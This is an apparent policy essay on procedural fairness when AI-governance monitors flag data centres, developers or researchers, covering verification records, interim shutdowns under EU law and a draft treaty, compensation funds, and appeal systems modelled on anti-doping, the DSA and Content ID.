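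The operator can also reproduce the trace with lawful work, an option offered in the specimen notice. This shows only that the work could have caused the alarm, so the committed job records must show that it was running at the time.

### What is still missing

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that most verification methods needed years of research and development. The 2026 tests have filled some gaps, mainly for inference and fine-tuning.

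| Part of the defence | Furthest test | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Committing to training records and re-running them | Jin and colleagues: fine-tuning of models up to 14 billion parameters | Large training runs from scratch |
| Exact replay | Cankaya: inference on four Nvidia chip models | Training, and chips from other makers |
| Hashing all traffic | Cankaya and colleagues: a design | A working device |
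| Accounting for power and chip-hours | Methods on paper | Secure sensors, and reliable estimates of operations from power |
| A computer both sides trust | Commercial enclaves | A facility that rival states would accept |

These gaps matter more in a dispute between states than in one between the European Commission and a company. The Commission could send an expert to watch a re-run on the company's own machines, but a rival government would worry that someone had tampered with the chips.

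### Second samples and athlete passports

Anti-doping authorities have long dealt with technical accusations that athletes deny. Under the 2021 World Anti-Doping Code, collectors divide a urine sample between two sealed bottles, A and B. If the laboratory finds a banned substance in A, the athlete can ask it to open and test B with the athlete or a representative present. If B does not confirm the result, the case based on that sample normally ends.

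An athlete's B sample can expose a mix-up or contamination in the laboratory. It can't help an athlete who unknowingly took a contaminated supplement, because both bottles hold the same urine. Similarly, a sealed second copy of a data centre's readings would reveal a corrupted file, but if the monitor had mistaken lawful work for a violation, re-running it on the copy would repeat the mistake. To catch that mistake, a second test has to measure something else, for example by re-running the jobs from their records.

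The seals must also resist tampering. Richard McLaren's 2016 investigation for the World Anti-Doping Agency found that Russian officials had secretly opened supposedly tamper-proof sample bottles at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi and replaced the urine.

The athlete biological passport is a closer parallel to an AI monitor, because it can lead to a ban without anyone finding a banned substance. Laboratories track an athlete's blood values over several years. A statistical model predicts the athlete's normal range from earlier results and flags a value that natural variation would produce at most one time in a hundred. The threshold for a whole sequence of values is one in a thousand.

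At the one-in-a-hundred threshold, 1,000 clean athletes who each gave ten samples would draw about 100 flags, so a flag alone can't justify an accusation. An expert who doesn't know the athlete's name reviews it first. If the expert suspects doping, two more join the review. If all three agree that doping is highly likely and any other cause highly unlikely, the athlete receives the file and can offer an explanation, such as illness or training at altitude. Charges normally follow only if the three experts still agree after reading the explanation.

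Experts can still be wrong, or at least unable to prove their case. In 2014 the International Cycling Union brought a doping case against the Czech rider Roman Kreuziger based on his biological passport, after its experts had rejected his explanation. A Czech tribunal cleared him. The union and the World Anti-Doping Agency appealed, then dropped the case in June 2015, citing new information.

An AI inspectorate could copy most of this procedure. It could compare each site with its own past, so that a site with an unusual but lawful pattern of activity would not be flagged every day. If a site had trained secretly from the start, its baseline would include the violation, so inspectors would have to check the first readings carefully. Hiding the operator's name would be harder than in sport, since a reviewer might recognise one of the few very large data centres from its power use alone. Blood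 experts can rely on studies of healthy people, but reviewers would have no equivalent, because nobody has published a comparable collection of power readings from ordinary commercial data centres.

### Missing logs and planted evidence

An operator that has lost some checkpoints can sometimes rebuild them by repeating the work from the last one it kept. The software by Jin and colleagues does this, but the rebuilt checkpoint must match the committed hash exactly, which requires deterministic code and the same hardware and software. An operator that can't rebuild its checkpoints can only argue that the gap in its records is too small to hide the alleged run. If logs for 500 chip-hours are missing and the run needed 2,800, the loss doesn't matter much.

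Logs can also be missing because of privacy rules. To limit leaks, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests keeping users' queries for only a short time, perhaps days. Northfield's notice came three weeks after the alleged run, by which time an operator with such a policy would have deleted its evidence. To preserve some evidence, the paper suggests that the verifier pick a random sample of the hashes soon after the work is done, without seeing the contents, and that the operator keep only the matching records. But if a later alarm concerns a particular afternoon, the sample may contain very little from it. Storage costs little, at around 0.01% of the cost of the inference.

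Advance commitments give only partial protection against planted evidence. They stop an outsider from inserting a false job into old records, but an employee with access could add one before the daily hash is computed. Accounting for chip-hours helps, because an invented run would have needed some. If re-runs confirm that genuine jobs used nearly all the capacity, too little was left for the invented run. But if the employee really did train a model on the company's chips, the alarm is true and the dispute is about whether the company is responsible.

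### Defences that would expose trade secrets

A developer may have to hand over its most valuable code to prove that it did nothing wrong. To protect the code, it could use outside experts bound to secrecy or let a machine do the checking. In the system by Jin and colleagues, the enclave reads the weights and reveals to the customer only whether the results match. The developer still has to trust the enclave's maker, and a Chinese company might not trust an American one.

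Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics alone, so nobody has to trust an enclave. The main obstacle is the computation they require. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that existing proofs take hundreds of seconds per query for models with billions of parameters. They propose a method that needs less computation, in which the prover commits to a record of the calculation and reveals a few randomly chosen entries.

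Proving how a model was trained is harder still. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that speed, a run of 100,000 steps would take almost three years to prove. *zkLLMPoT* instead proves properties of a finished checkpoint without revealing the weights or the data. Such a proof could support a claim about the finished model, but a developer accused of exceeding a computation cap has to account for the training itself.

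*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that proofs of training hide the model and the data but not the training procedure, because the checker needs to know which procedure the proof is about. Even a fast proof would reveal the procedure, so a sealed re-run would better protect a developer whose advantage lies in its training method.

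## What can be done to the accused before the case is decided

An operator may need days or weeks to gather its records, have some of the recorded computations re-run and account for its chip-hours. A large cluster could finish a banned training run in that time. A regulator that waits for the defence may therefore act too late, but one that acts at once will sometimes shut down a site that has broken no rules.

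### Training time and reply time

Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its peak speed in an 8-bit number format, which gives about 10^15 operations a second. They call this realistic but optimistic. On that assumption, n chips reach the MIRI draft's ban at 10^24 FLOP in

t = 10^24 / (n × 10^15) seconds, or about 11,600 / n days

| H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP (approval needed) | Time to 10^24 FLOP (banned) |
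|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years |
| 200 | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours |
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours |

The largest clusters could break a training cap before any reply period in force or in the MIRI draft ends. The European Commission must give a company at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings. EU law has no cap on training, but if it had the MIRI draft's, a cluster of about 550 chips could break it within those 21 days. Under the draft, a state accused by another state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues halved the ten days in the Chemical Weapons Convention because AI changes quickly. In five days, 10,000 chips could perform 4.3 × 10^24 operations, more than four times the draft's limit. A state must open a suspected site to a challenge inspection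 within 24 hours, but only after the United States and China have both approved it.

Waiting may be less dangerous than these figures suggest. Anyone can already download DeepSeek-R1, which took more computation to train than the draft would allow, and Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level they expect to be dangerous. But they cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, which would shrink the margin. A cluster of 100,000 chips would also pass 4 × 10^25 FLOP in the same five days. Once someone copies the finished weights to another site, no later order can reliably recall them.

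### The Mathews test

American courts decide when the government may act first and hear the person afterwards using a general test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). George Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 he filled in a questionnaire about his health. A state agency concluded from his answers and his medical reports that he was no longer disabled, and the government stopped his payments. He argued that it owed him a hearing first, and two lower courts agreed.

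The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the lower courts. It weighed the private interest at stake against the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure. It also considered the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and how far more safeguards would reduce it. Eldridge lost partly because the decision rested on doctors' reports, which the Court thought reliable. A later hearing could also correct a wrong decision, since a claimant who won it received full back payment, according to *Mathews v. Eldridge 424 U.S. 319 (1976)*, an encyclopedia entry on the case. The wait for a decision after that hearing was more than a year. In dissent, Justice Brennan pointed out that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their home and furniture.

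A flagged operator has a stronger claim to an early hearing than Eldridge had, because a flag is much less reliable than a medical report. In the worked example of 1,000 data centres, only 26% of flags were true. But the government's interest is stronger too, and American courts allow it to act before a hearing when a danger is urgent. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors close a coal mine immediately if it posed an imminent danger. The mine's owner could ask for temporary relief, and the government had to respond within five days.

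### The price of a five-day shutdown

Legal economists rewrite the Mathews test as a comparison of costs and benefits. A hearing before the shutdown is worth holding if

s × L > C + q × D

where s is the probability that the hearing prevents a wrongful shutdown, L is the operator's loss from such a shutdown, and C is the cost of the hearing. The last term is the chance that the flag is true, q, multiplied by D, the expected harm from letting a real run continue during the hearing.

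If a regulator shut down a flagged cluster of 10,000 H100s for five days, the operator would lose $2.4 million at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists rents from $1.49 to $6.98 per chip-hour, and Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 for a group of chips that includes the H100. The loss could be higher, because customers may leave and replacement chips may be scarce. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents when demand surged.

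If a one-day hearing costs $100,000 and clears half of the innocent operators, s is half of 74%, or 37%. Each hearing then saves innocent operators $890,000 on average, or $790,000 after subtracting its cost. Dividing that by 26% gives about $3 million, so the regulator should hold the hearing first only if a day's delay in stopping a real run would do less harm than that.

A one-in-a-million chance of a $10 trillion disaster is an expected loss of $10 million. An official who put the chance at one in 100,000 would shut the cluster down before the case was decided, even if only 3% of flags were true. The answer depends almost entirely on D, which nobody can measure and which people who support a treaty on AI will tend to think is large. Used this way, the test would give an accused operator very little protection.

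### Interim measures in the EU

Under Article 5(3) of its 2026 regulation, the European Commission can order interim measures against a model provider before opening a case, such as keeping a model off the market. This requires a prima facie finding, meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. Because the Act does not cap training, an order is more likely to concern a release than a training run.

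The article sets no end date for an order and provides no compensation. The Commission has similar powers under EU competition law and the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, but there it must limit each order to a fixed, renewable period. A company might also challenge the power itself, because the regulation rests on two provisions of the AI Act that let the Commission set the procedure for evaluations and fines. A court might doubt that those provisions cover an order to keep a model off the market.

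The regulation does not require a hearing before an interim measure. Article 94 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by applying the EU's product-safety procedure to model providers. A provider gets at least ten working days to comment on a planned measure. If urgency makes that impossible, the authority must hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure. Interim measures are urgent by definition, so the hearing will usually come after the measure.

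The Commission may not move quickly. In 2019 it used its competition powers to issue an interim order against the chipmaker Broadcom, its first such order in 18 years. The order came almost four months after its statement of objections, enough time for 10,000 chips to complete almost 100 banned runs.

### Shutdown under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft allows much faster action. Under Article VII, operators of declared clusters accept continuous monitoring, which may include mechanisms that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely if it cannot verify compliance. Operators must power off their chips whenever the coalition's technical body judges that its methods do not give enough assurance, and inspectors then check that the chips stay off. The technical body can also limit the chips' speed or their connections to each other.

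The technical body can order a shutdown without any evidence against the operator. A broken sensor could be enough, as could lawful work that nobody knows how to check. The operator would have no accusation to answer and could only try to make its site easier to verify. Scher and colleagues defend this by arguing that owners could probably bypass today's remote monitoring, so chips without inspectors on site should stay off until such monitoring matures.

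The draft sets no time limit on these shutdowns. By contrast, if the head of the technical body changes a FLOP threshold in an emergency, the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The same rule would suit shutdowns, though 30 days is a long time for an innocent cloud provider to go without its chips.

A company's protection against a wrong order depends on its nationality. The Council acts only by consensus, and either the United States or China can veto a decision of the technical body, so each can shield its own companies. The governments of France and Brazil have no veto, and a company there cannot use the draft's dispute procedure itself because only states can.

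### Monitors that can also punish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* urges caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement. It describes chips that slow down unless they regularly receive a signed confirmation of compliance. This would make a hidden data centre nearly useless, but a government that controlled the signatures could cripple a rival's AI industry by withholding them. Honest operators' chips would also slow down if a cyberattack took the signing office offline.

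One safeguard in the paper requires several parties to approve any enforcement action. This makes abuse harder, but it also lets one party block a justified shutdown, as the American and Chinese vetoes would. Another option is to let a small set of chips on the monitored side issue the licences while the verifier watches all communication with those chips. The verifier would know about every licence but could not refuse one. This would protect innocent operators from a malicious verifier, but someone else would have to stop a guilty operator.

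### Matching the measure to the proof

For ambiguous findings, the same paper suggests that the verifier ask for clarification, then check the suspect's work more heavily, then use more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, the verifier would demand that the suspect turn off some or all of its clusters during the investigation. The paper also suggests imposing part of a penalty, or imposing a penalty with some probability, to deter a party from hiding a large violation among several ambiguous ones. If only 26% of flags were true, a regulator that imposed partial penalties based on a flag alone would punish almost three innocent operators for each guilty one.

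The proof a measure needs should depend on what it would cost an innocent operator. On average, a measure that stops a secret run prevents more harm than it causes if

q > L / (L + H)

where H is the expected harm that it prevents. The regulator could stop a secret run at a 10,000-chip inference site in several ways. It could limit the connections between groups of chips, which hampers training far more than inference. If this cost an innocent site 5% of five days' rent, the loss would be $120,000. A five-day pause would cost $2.4 million. Seizing the chips would cost about $310 million at the price Scher and colleagues give.

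| Measure | Chance of guilt needed if H is $1 million | If H is $10 million | If H is $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit connections | 11% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Pause for five days | 71% | 19% | 2% |
| Seize the chips | 99.7% | 97% | 76% |

A flag with a 26% chance of being true would justify limiting connections at all three levels of harm. It would justify a pause if the harm were $10 million but not if it were $1 million, and it would not justify seizure at any level. A regulator can therefore start with the cheapest measure, limiting connections, within hours and without first settling how dangerous a secret run is.

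Network equipment that the regulator can control must be installed before anyone flags a possible violation, so that the regulator can limit the speed of the links between the accused's chips. Because that equipment would be a tool for both verification and enforcement, it should only be able to slow the links, and only for a few days at a time. The limit would suit some sites badly, such as a weather-forecasting computer that needs fast links between its chips. Slowing those links could harm the owner as much as pausing the computer.

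A workable scale might look like this. The time limits are suggestions, and the regulator could extend them only with new evidence.

| Measure | Proof needed | Who decides | Lapses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserve records | A flag that the regulator can reproduce | An inspector | 60 days |
| Add monitoring | The same, after a person has looked for innocent causes | An inspector | 30 days |
| Slow the links between chips | A reviewed flag with at least a one-in-four chance of being true | A senior official | 10 days |
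| Pause the site | A flag and a different kind of evidence that together make a breach more likely than not | Two independent bodies | 5 days |
| Seize chips | A final finding of a serious breach | A court | No automatic limit |

A regulator may sometimes have to pause a site before it has a second kind of evidence, for example if the operator refuses to let inspectors in or starts moving its chips. The two bodies could treat that conduct as evidence, but they should not treat a slow reply the same way, since many honest people failed to answer Michigan's questionnaires.

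### Expiry and a fast hearing

If a pause expires automatically, the regulator must present a stronger case to extend it. Another flag from the same monitor should not be enough to renew the pause. The monitor could flag a site almost every day because its lawful work resembles training, and repeated renewals would shut the site permanently.

A hearing within 48 hours of a pause would be demanding but possible for an operator with good records. In tests by Jin and colleagues, a trusted machine took at most two minutes to re-run one block of fine-tuning. At that speed, it could re-run 299 samples in ten hours. If all of them matched, the hearing could conclude with 95% confidence that less than 1% of the recorded work is false. At a site with 10,000 chips, 1% of five days' work is 4.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is above the draft's threshold for approval but far below its threshold for a ban. The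 hearing could therefore largely rule out a banned run, but not a smaller unapproved one. Larger jobs would take longer to re-run, and the operator would still have to account for its chip-hours.

If the pause expires before the regulator has proved a violation, a guilty operator can continue its run from the last checkpoint. The regulator can reduce this risk by keeping the extra monitoring and the slowed links for the rest of the ten days. A site with poor records would probably stay slowed longest, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.

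### Compensation for the wrongly accused

Existing law would probably give a wrongly paused company very little compensation. In 2013 the European Commission blocked UPS's purchase of TNT, a rival delivery company, relying partly on an economic model whose final version it had not shown to UPS. The General Court annulled the decision for that reason in 2017, but by then FedEx had bought TNT. UPS sued for about €1.7 billion. In 2022 the court accepted that the Commission had seriously breached UPS's rights but awarded nothing, because UPS had not proved that the breach caused its loss.

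American operators might have no better claim to compensation. The Constitution requires payment when the government takes private property, and Scher and colleagues mention this rule as a way to move chips into monitored sites. But in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, so a five-day pause would be unlikely to qualify. The MIRI draft does not provide for payment after a wrongful shutdown.

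A dedicated fund could pay instead. If each of the 1,000 data centres in the worked example had 10,000 chips, and the inspectorate paused a site for five days after every false flag, the 365 false flags would cost innocent operators about $880 million a year. Renting all ten million chips for the year would cost about $175 billion, so a levy on operators of 0.5% of that amount would cover the losses. Without the fund, the operators of the roughly 300 innocent sites that were flagged would bear the entire cost.

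Compensation might weaken enforcement, because officials who had to pay for their mistakes could hesitate to stop a dangerous run. In the example, an inspectorate that paused a site after every flag would pay $2.4 million for each false flag, which works out to about $6.8 million for each true one. If officials would let a secret run continue rather than pay $6.8 million, they do not think it is very dangerous, so they had little reason to pause sites before a hearing. The objection is stronger when the inspectorate has a fixed budget, because a few expensive mistakes could use up the money it needs for inspections. To avoid this, the levy could pay for errors up to the false-alarm rate the inspectorate published in advance, and the inspectorate could pay for the rest, so it would still have a reason to improve its monitor.

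Some operators might try to profit from compensation. Programs that imitate training fooled every classifier that Kimpson and colleagues tried, so the owner of an idle cluster could run such a program, be ordered to pause and claim $2.4 million. Paying only for work that customers had already ordered would remove most of that incentive. Some guilty operators would also receive money because the regulator could not prove its case. The fund could refuse anyone who had not kept the required records, but that would also exclude some honest operators whose logging had failed.

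The payment also has to arrive quickly. Eldridge could have recovered all his benefits and still not got his home back. A start-up with a few weeks of cash cannot wait a year for $2.4 million the way a large cloud provider can, so the fund should make a partial payment as soon as a pause lapses without a finding.

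## Appeals by researchers and small developers

A student who loses an account or a job because of a false alarm cannot send engineers and lawyers to a hearing within 48 hours. The European Commission's procedure for large AI companies would not suit the student either, because it depends on the accused being able to pay outside experts to read the file. Social media platforms have faced this problem on a larger scale than any regulator. Software makes many of their decisions to remove posts and close accounts, and few users have the time or money to contest one.

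### The route under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users contest platforms' moderation decisions without going to court. Under Article 17, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must send the user a statement of reasons. The platform must give the facts, the law or platform rule the user allegedly broke, and the ways to appeal. It must also disclose whether software found the content and what part software played in the decision.

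Article 20 then gives the user at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Software may help process the complaint but may not decide it alone, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome. A user who is still unhappy can go to an outside dispute body that a national regulator has certified. Under Article 21, these bodies must be "impartial and independent" and charge users little or nothing, as Hughes (2026) explains in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*. Platforms cover the costs and must engage with the process in good faith, but they do not have to follow the body's decision. The user can still sue.

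According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' internal systems in the Act's first two years, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. Outside bodies handled far fewer disputes. In the first half of 2025 they reviewed about 1,800 over Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform in 52% of the cases they closed.

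A complaint system helps only people who can find it. In October 2025 the European Commission raised concerns about how Facebook and Instagram handled complaints, and on 30 November 2026 it made promises by their owner, Meta, legally binding. Meta has four months to carry them out, according to the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) reports that users previously needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content. Meta promised to cut this to two.

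### Winning without a remedy

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin that Hughes runs, asks the platform that made the accusation for the disputed content. If the platform does not send it within 30 days, the centre may make a default decision in the user's favour. Its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) covers the year to September 2026, in which the centre received 43,000 disputes. The centre asked Google for more than 850 pieces of content and received two.

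About 10,000 of the centre's 16,800 decisions that year were defaults, most of them over suspended accounts, according to The Journal's *Social media platforms failing to remove reported fraud content*. An earlier report, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* (2026), counted more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspensions, of which the centre had been able to review fewer than 150. Platforms sometimes replied that they could not find the post that had led to the ban.

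A default decision at least penalizes the accuser for staying silent, whereas Michigan's fraud system penalized the accused. But the platform can ignore the decision. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports on User Rights, a similar body in Berlin. TikTok handled the content as User Rights recommended in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's platforms did so in about 13%. Users who complained about Meta got what they wanted less than 7% of the time. Two of the five writers work for User Rights, so they have an interest in making platforms look uncooperative. But User Rights presumably also wants to attract users, so it is unlikely to have invented such a low success rate.

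An appeal body for accused researchers should therefore be able to order a remedy, such as reopening an account. Otherwise, a researcher may wait two months (the Dublin centre's average was 65 days) for a decision that has no effect.

### Content ID

YouTube's copyright system, Content ID, compares each uploaded video with a library of files from music companies, film studios and other rightsholders. When it finds a match, it makes a claim on the rightsholder's behalf, and the rightsholder usually chooses to take the advertising revenue. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 0.54% of automatic claims and 1.13% of manual claims. That would be about 12 million disputes, and uploaders won over 65% of them.

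The claimant, rather than YouTube, answers the dispute. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claim expires if the claimant does not respond within 30 days, and that YouTube counts this as a dispute resolved in the uploader's favor. Some of the 65% were therefore disputes that the claimant never answered, perhaps because the video earned very little. An uploader whose dispute fails can appeal, and in 2025 uploaders won 75% of those appeals. If the two sides still disagree, YouTube restores the video unless the claimant goes to court. YouTube counted 10,698 claims at this stage in 2025, and fewer than 1% led to a lawsuit.

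The expiry rule requires almost no effort from the uploader and would be easy to copy. But uploaders may give up early because a claimant can answer an appeal with a formal removal request. The uploader then risks a copyright strike, and three strikes can close a channel. The low dispute rate probably reflects this risk as well as the accuracy of the matching.

### What a reversal rate can tell

Neither a high reversal rate nor a low number of appeals shows how often the accuser is wrong, because neither covers the decisions that nobody appealed. Suppose a platform makes a million decisions, users appeal 1% of them, and reviewers reverse half of the appealed ones. If the reviewers are always right, 5,000 of the appealed decisions were wrong and 5,000 were correct. Nobody has reviewed the other 990,000, so the true error rate could be anywhere from 0.5%, if all of those were correct, to 99.5%,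 if all were wrong.

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about who appeals. Let R be the share of appeals that succeed, and suppose that wrongly accused users are r times as likely to appeal as rightly accused ones. The error rate among all decisions is then

e = R / (R + r × (1 − R))

| How much likelier the wrongly accused are to appeal (r) | True error rate if half of appeals succeed |
|---|---|
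| Half as likely | 67% |
| Equally likely | 50% |
| 10 times | 9% |
| 50 times | 2% |
| 199 times | 0.5% |

The last row is the extreme case in which every wrongly accused user appeals. The first row is more plausible than it looks, because a professional spammer can appeal every ban with a script, while an honest user may open a new account instead of appealing.

Overturn rates also depend on which cases are counted and on the denominator. The Dublin centre overturned platforms in 74% of the nearly 5,000 cases in which it saw the content. As a share of all its decisions, the figure is about 81% if defaults count as wins for the user and about 22% if only reviewed reversals count. Many of the disputes also came from people who had reported a post that the platform then left up, so they concerned an alleged violation the platform hadn't acted on, not a false accusation. In the year to March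 2026, the centre overturned 59% of the decisions it reviewed. The figure was 52% for removed posts and 35% for suspended accounts, though the last one rests on a small number of cases. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* shows that its platform Tumblr approved 42% of appeals by EU users in the second half of 2025, or 47% excluding duplicates.

Reversals still give a minimum count of errors, and a sudden change in the reversal rate is a reason to look for a cause. To find the error rate, someone has to review a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. If 40 of 1,000 sampled decisions are wrong, the true rate is probably between 3% and 5%. A review of that size is a modest amount of work for a regulator, and it measures the error rate far better than appeals do.

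### Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Both the sample and the appeals depend on reviewers noticing when the software is wrong. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

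In 2020, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found more independence among staff at a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who use a computed risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A software fault had miscalculated some of the scores, and staff were less likely to follow the recommendation in those cases, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The study observed real decisions, but it was not a controlled experiment because the fault was accidental. The staff had also spoken to the caller, so they knew things that the score left out, whereas the radiologists had only the image that the AI had supposedly read.

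A reviewer who sees only the monitor's input and score will often agree with the monitor, so the reviewer also needs the accused's explanation and records, and the authority to act on them. In 2022 the New York Times reported that Google had closed a San Francisco father's account after its software flagged medical photographs he had taken of his son for a doctor. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google still refused to restore the account.

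Poor review also distorts the reversal rate. In the example of a million decisions, reviewers reversed 5,000 of 10,000. If they caught only half of the errors they saw and never reversed a correct decision, all 10,000 appeals were justified, and the 50% reversal rate would measure how often reviewers caught the software's errors, not how often the software made them.

### Bans by AI companies

AI companies already close accounts on suspicion of misuse, including attempts to get help with biological weapons or hacking. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes how often it bans users and how often it reverses those bans. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the latest figures, and an earlier edition of that page (January 2026 update) and Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) give older ones. No AI Lockout, a campaign for users who have lost their accounts, relays the company's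 appeal numbers for late 2025.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold from late 2025 to early 2026, while the share of banned users who appealed stayed between 3% and 4%. The share of appeals that succeeded tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more generous. If the reviewers were right to reverse 42,000 bans, at least that many were wrongful. If wrongly banned users were ten times as likely to appeal as other banned users, the estimated error rate is 1.2%, or about 130,000 accounts. If both groups were equally likely to appeal, the estimate is about 1.2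 million accounts.

The totals don't separate suspected weapons research from other causes. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, the company also bans accounts created in countries it does not serve and accounts that break its terms in other ways. A scientist therefore can't learn from the totals how often the company mistakes legitimate biology for a threat. Such mistakes are plausible, because a toxicologist or a security tester asks about the same things as an attacker. Publishing the number of bans, appeals and reversals for each reason would take the company little effort.

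Users appeal to Anthropic through a form that they can reach only by logging in with the banned account. It is unclear whether EU users can then go to an outside body. Articles 20 and 21 of the Digital Services Act apply to online platforms that spread users' content to the public, which a chatbot doesn't do in a private conversation. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine in August 2026, but the two articles do not cover search engines. Anthropic accepts that some of its services fall under the Act and reports on them in its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). EU data protection law also lets individuals demand human intervention when a purely automated decision significantly affects them, but a company could reply that losing access to a chatbot is not significant enough.

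Some companies try to prevent false alarms by vetting people in advance. In 2025 OpenAI announced a programme to give vetted life-science customers less restricted versions of its models, and Anthropic said that it could exempt vetted users with legitimate needs from its filters against biological weapons. These arrangements work well for a university laboratory with a compliance office, but a self-employed researcher finds it harder both to prove a legitimate purpose and to fight a ban.

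### Researchers accused of banned work

An accusation of breaking a treaty's limits on research would be much less definite than one of breaking a platform's rules on nudity. Articles VIII and IX of the MIRI draft provide for interviews with researchers, tracking of where they work, and penalties. Scher and colleagues describe the restrictions on research as narrowly targeted but expect that they may expand.

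A monitor that read papers and code would mostly flag innocent authors. Suppose researchers publish 200,000 papers and programs a year, 200 of which contain banned work, and the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would raise 180 correct flags and about 2,000 false ones, so about 8% of flags would be correct. Unlike a social media platform, an inspectorate could have a specialist examine every flag before anyone contacted the author. At ten hours each, the roughly 2,200 flags would take about 22,000 hours, a year's work for about a dozen people.

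To keep these specialists from deferring to the monitor, the inspectorate could withhold the score and mix flagged papers with others that the monitor had passed. It could also include papers that an expert panel had judged harmless. If reviewers judged many of those harmful, the inspectorate would learn that its review was unreliable before accusing anyone.

Content moderation also shows that a right to appeal achieves little when the accused can't tell what the rule forbids. The student with the medical-imaging code could reasonably believe that a ban on frontier AI research did not cover the code, while a reviewer might object that the same method would work for chatbots. A rule that listed the forbidden techniques and the size of model they apply to would be much easier to follow, and findings under it would be much easier to contest. It would also be easier to evade, since someone could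 test a forbidden technique only on smaller models, which is probably why drafters would prefer general wording.

### Asking first

Advance rulings would let drafters keep some general wording without leaving researchers to guess what is allowed. A researcher describes a project, and the regulator says whether it is allowed. If the regulator approves the project, it cannot later punish work that matches the description. The US Commerce Department does something similar for exports, with deadlines of 14 days for classifying a product and 30 days for an advisory opinion.

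The answer may be wrong, so the researcher needs a way to appeal. In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the US State Department whether he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. The department said yes, because the rules treated encryption software as a munition. He sued in 1995 with the support of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In 1999 an appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew that judgment to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules in early 2000. Bernstein's question took more than seven years to settle, and few students could have continued that long without free lawyers.

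The regulator could apply the expiry rule from Content ID to publication. An author unsure whether a paper was lawful would submit it before publishing, and could publish after 30 days if the regulator had not objected with reasons. An overloaded office might miss the deadline and let harmful work through, and nobody can withdraw a published method. Allowing one 30-day extension, which a senior official would have to justify in writing, would reduce that risk. An author who published without asking should still be able to argue that the work was lawful.

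### Paying for a defence

At $2 per chip-hour, a small developer could reach the draft treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP for about $5,600, which is less than many lawyers would charge to answer an accusation of doing so without approval. The cheapest defence is a record that somebody else already keeps. If a developer rented 1,000 chip-hours from a cloud company, the bill shows that the job could have used about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP, or twice that if the chips ran at their peak speed. Both figures are below the threshold, so the bill is a good defence unless the developer may have used other chips. The rules should require cloud companies to keep such records and give customers certified copies.

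No simple document, such as a bill, can settle a dispute over research, so the accused will need a lawyer and an expert. Under the Digital Services Act, the platform pays for cases before dispute bodies and the user risks almost nothing. An inspectorate could likewise pay a fixed sum towards the defence of anyone it accuses. If specialists let 300 of the 2,200 flags go forward and each defence cost $20,000, the total would be $6 million a year. Some guilty researchers would get free lawyers, as some guilty defendants do in criminal courts.

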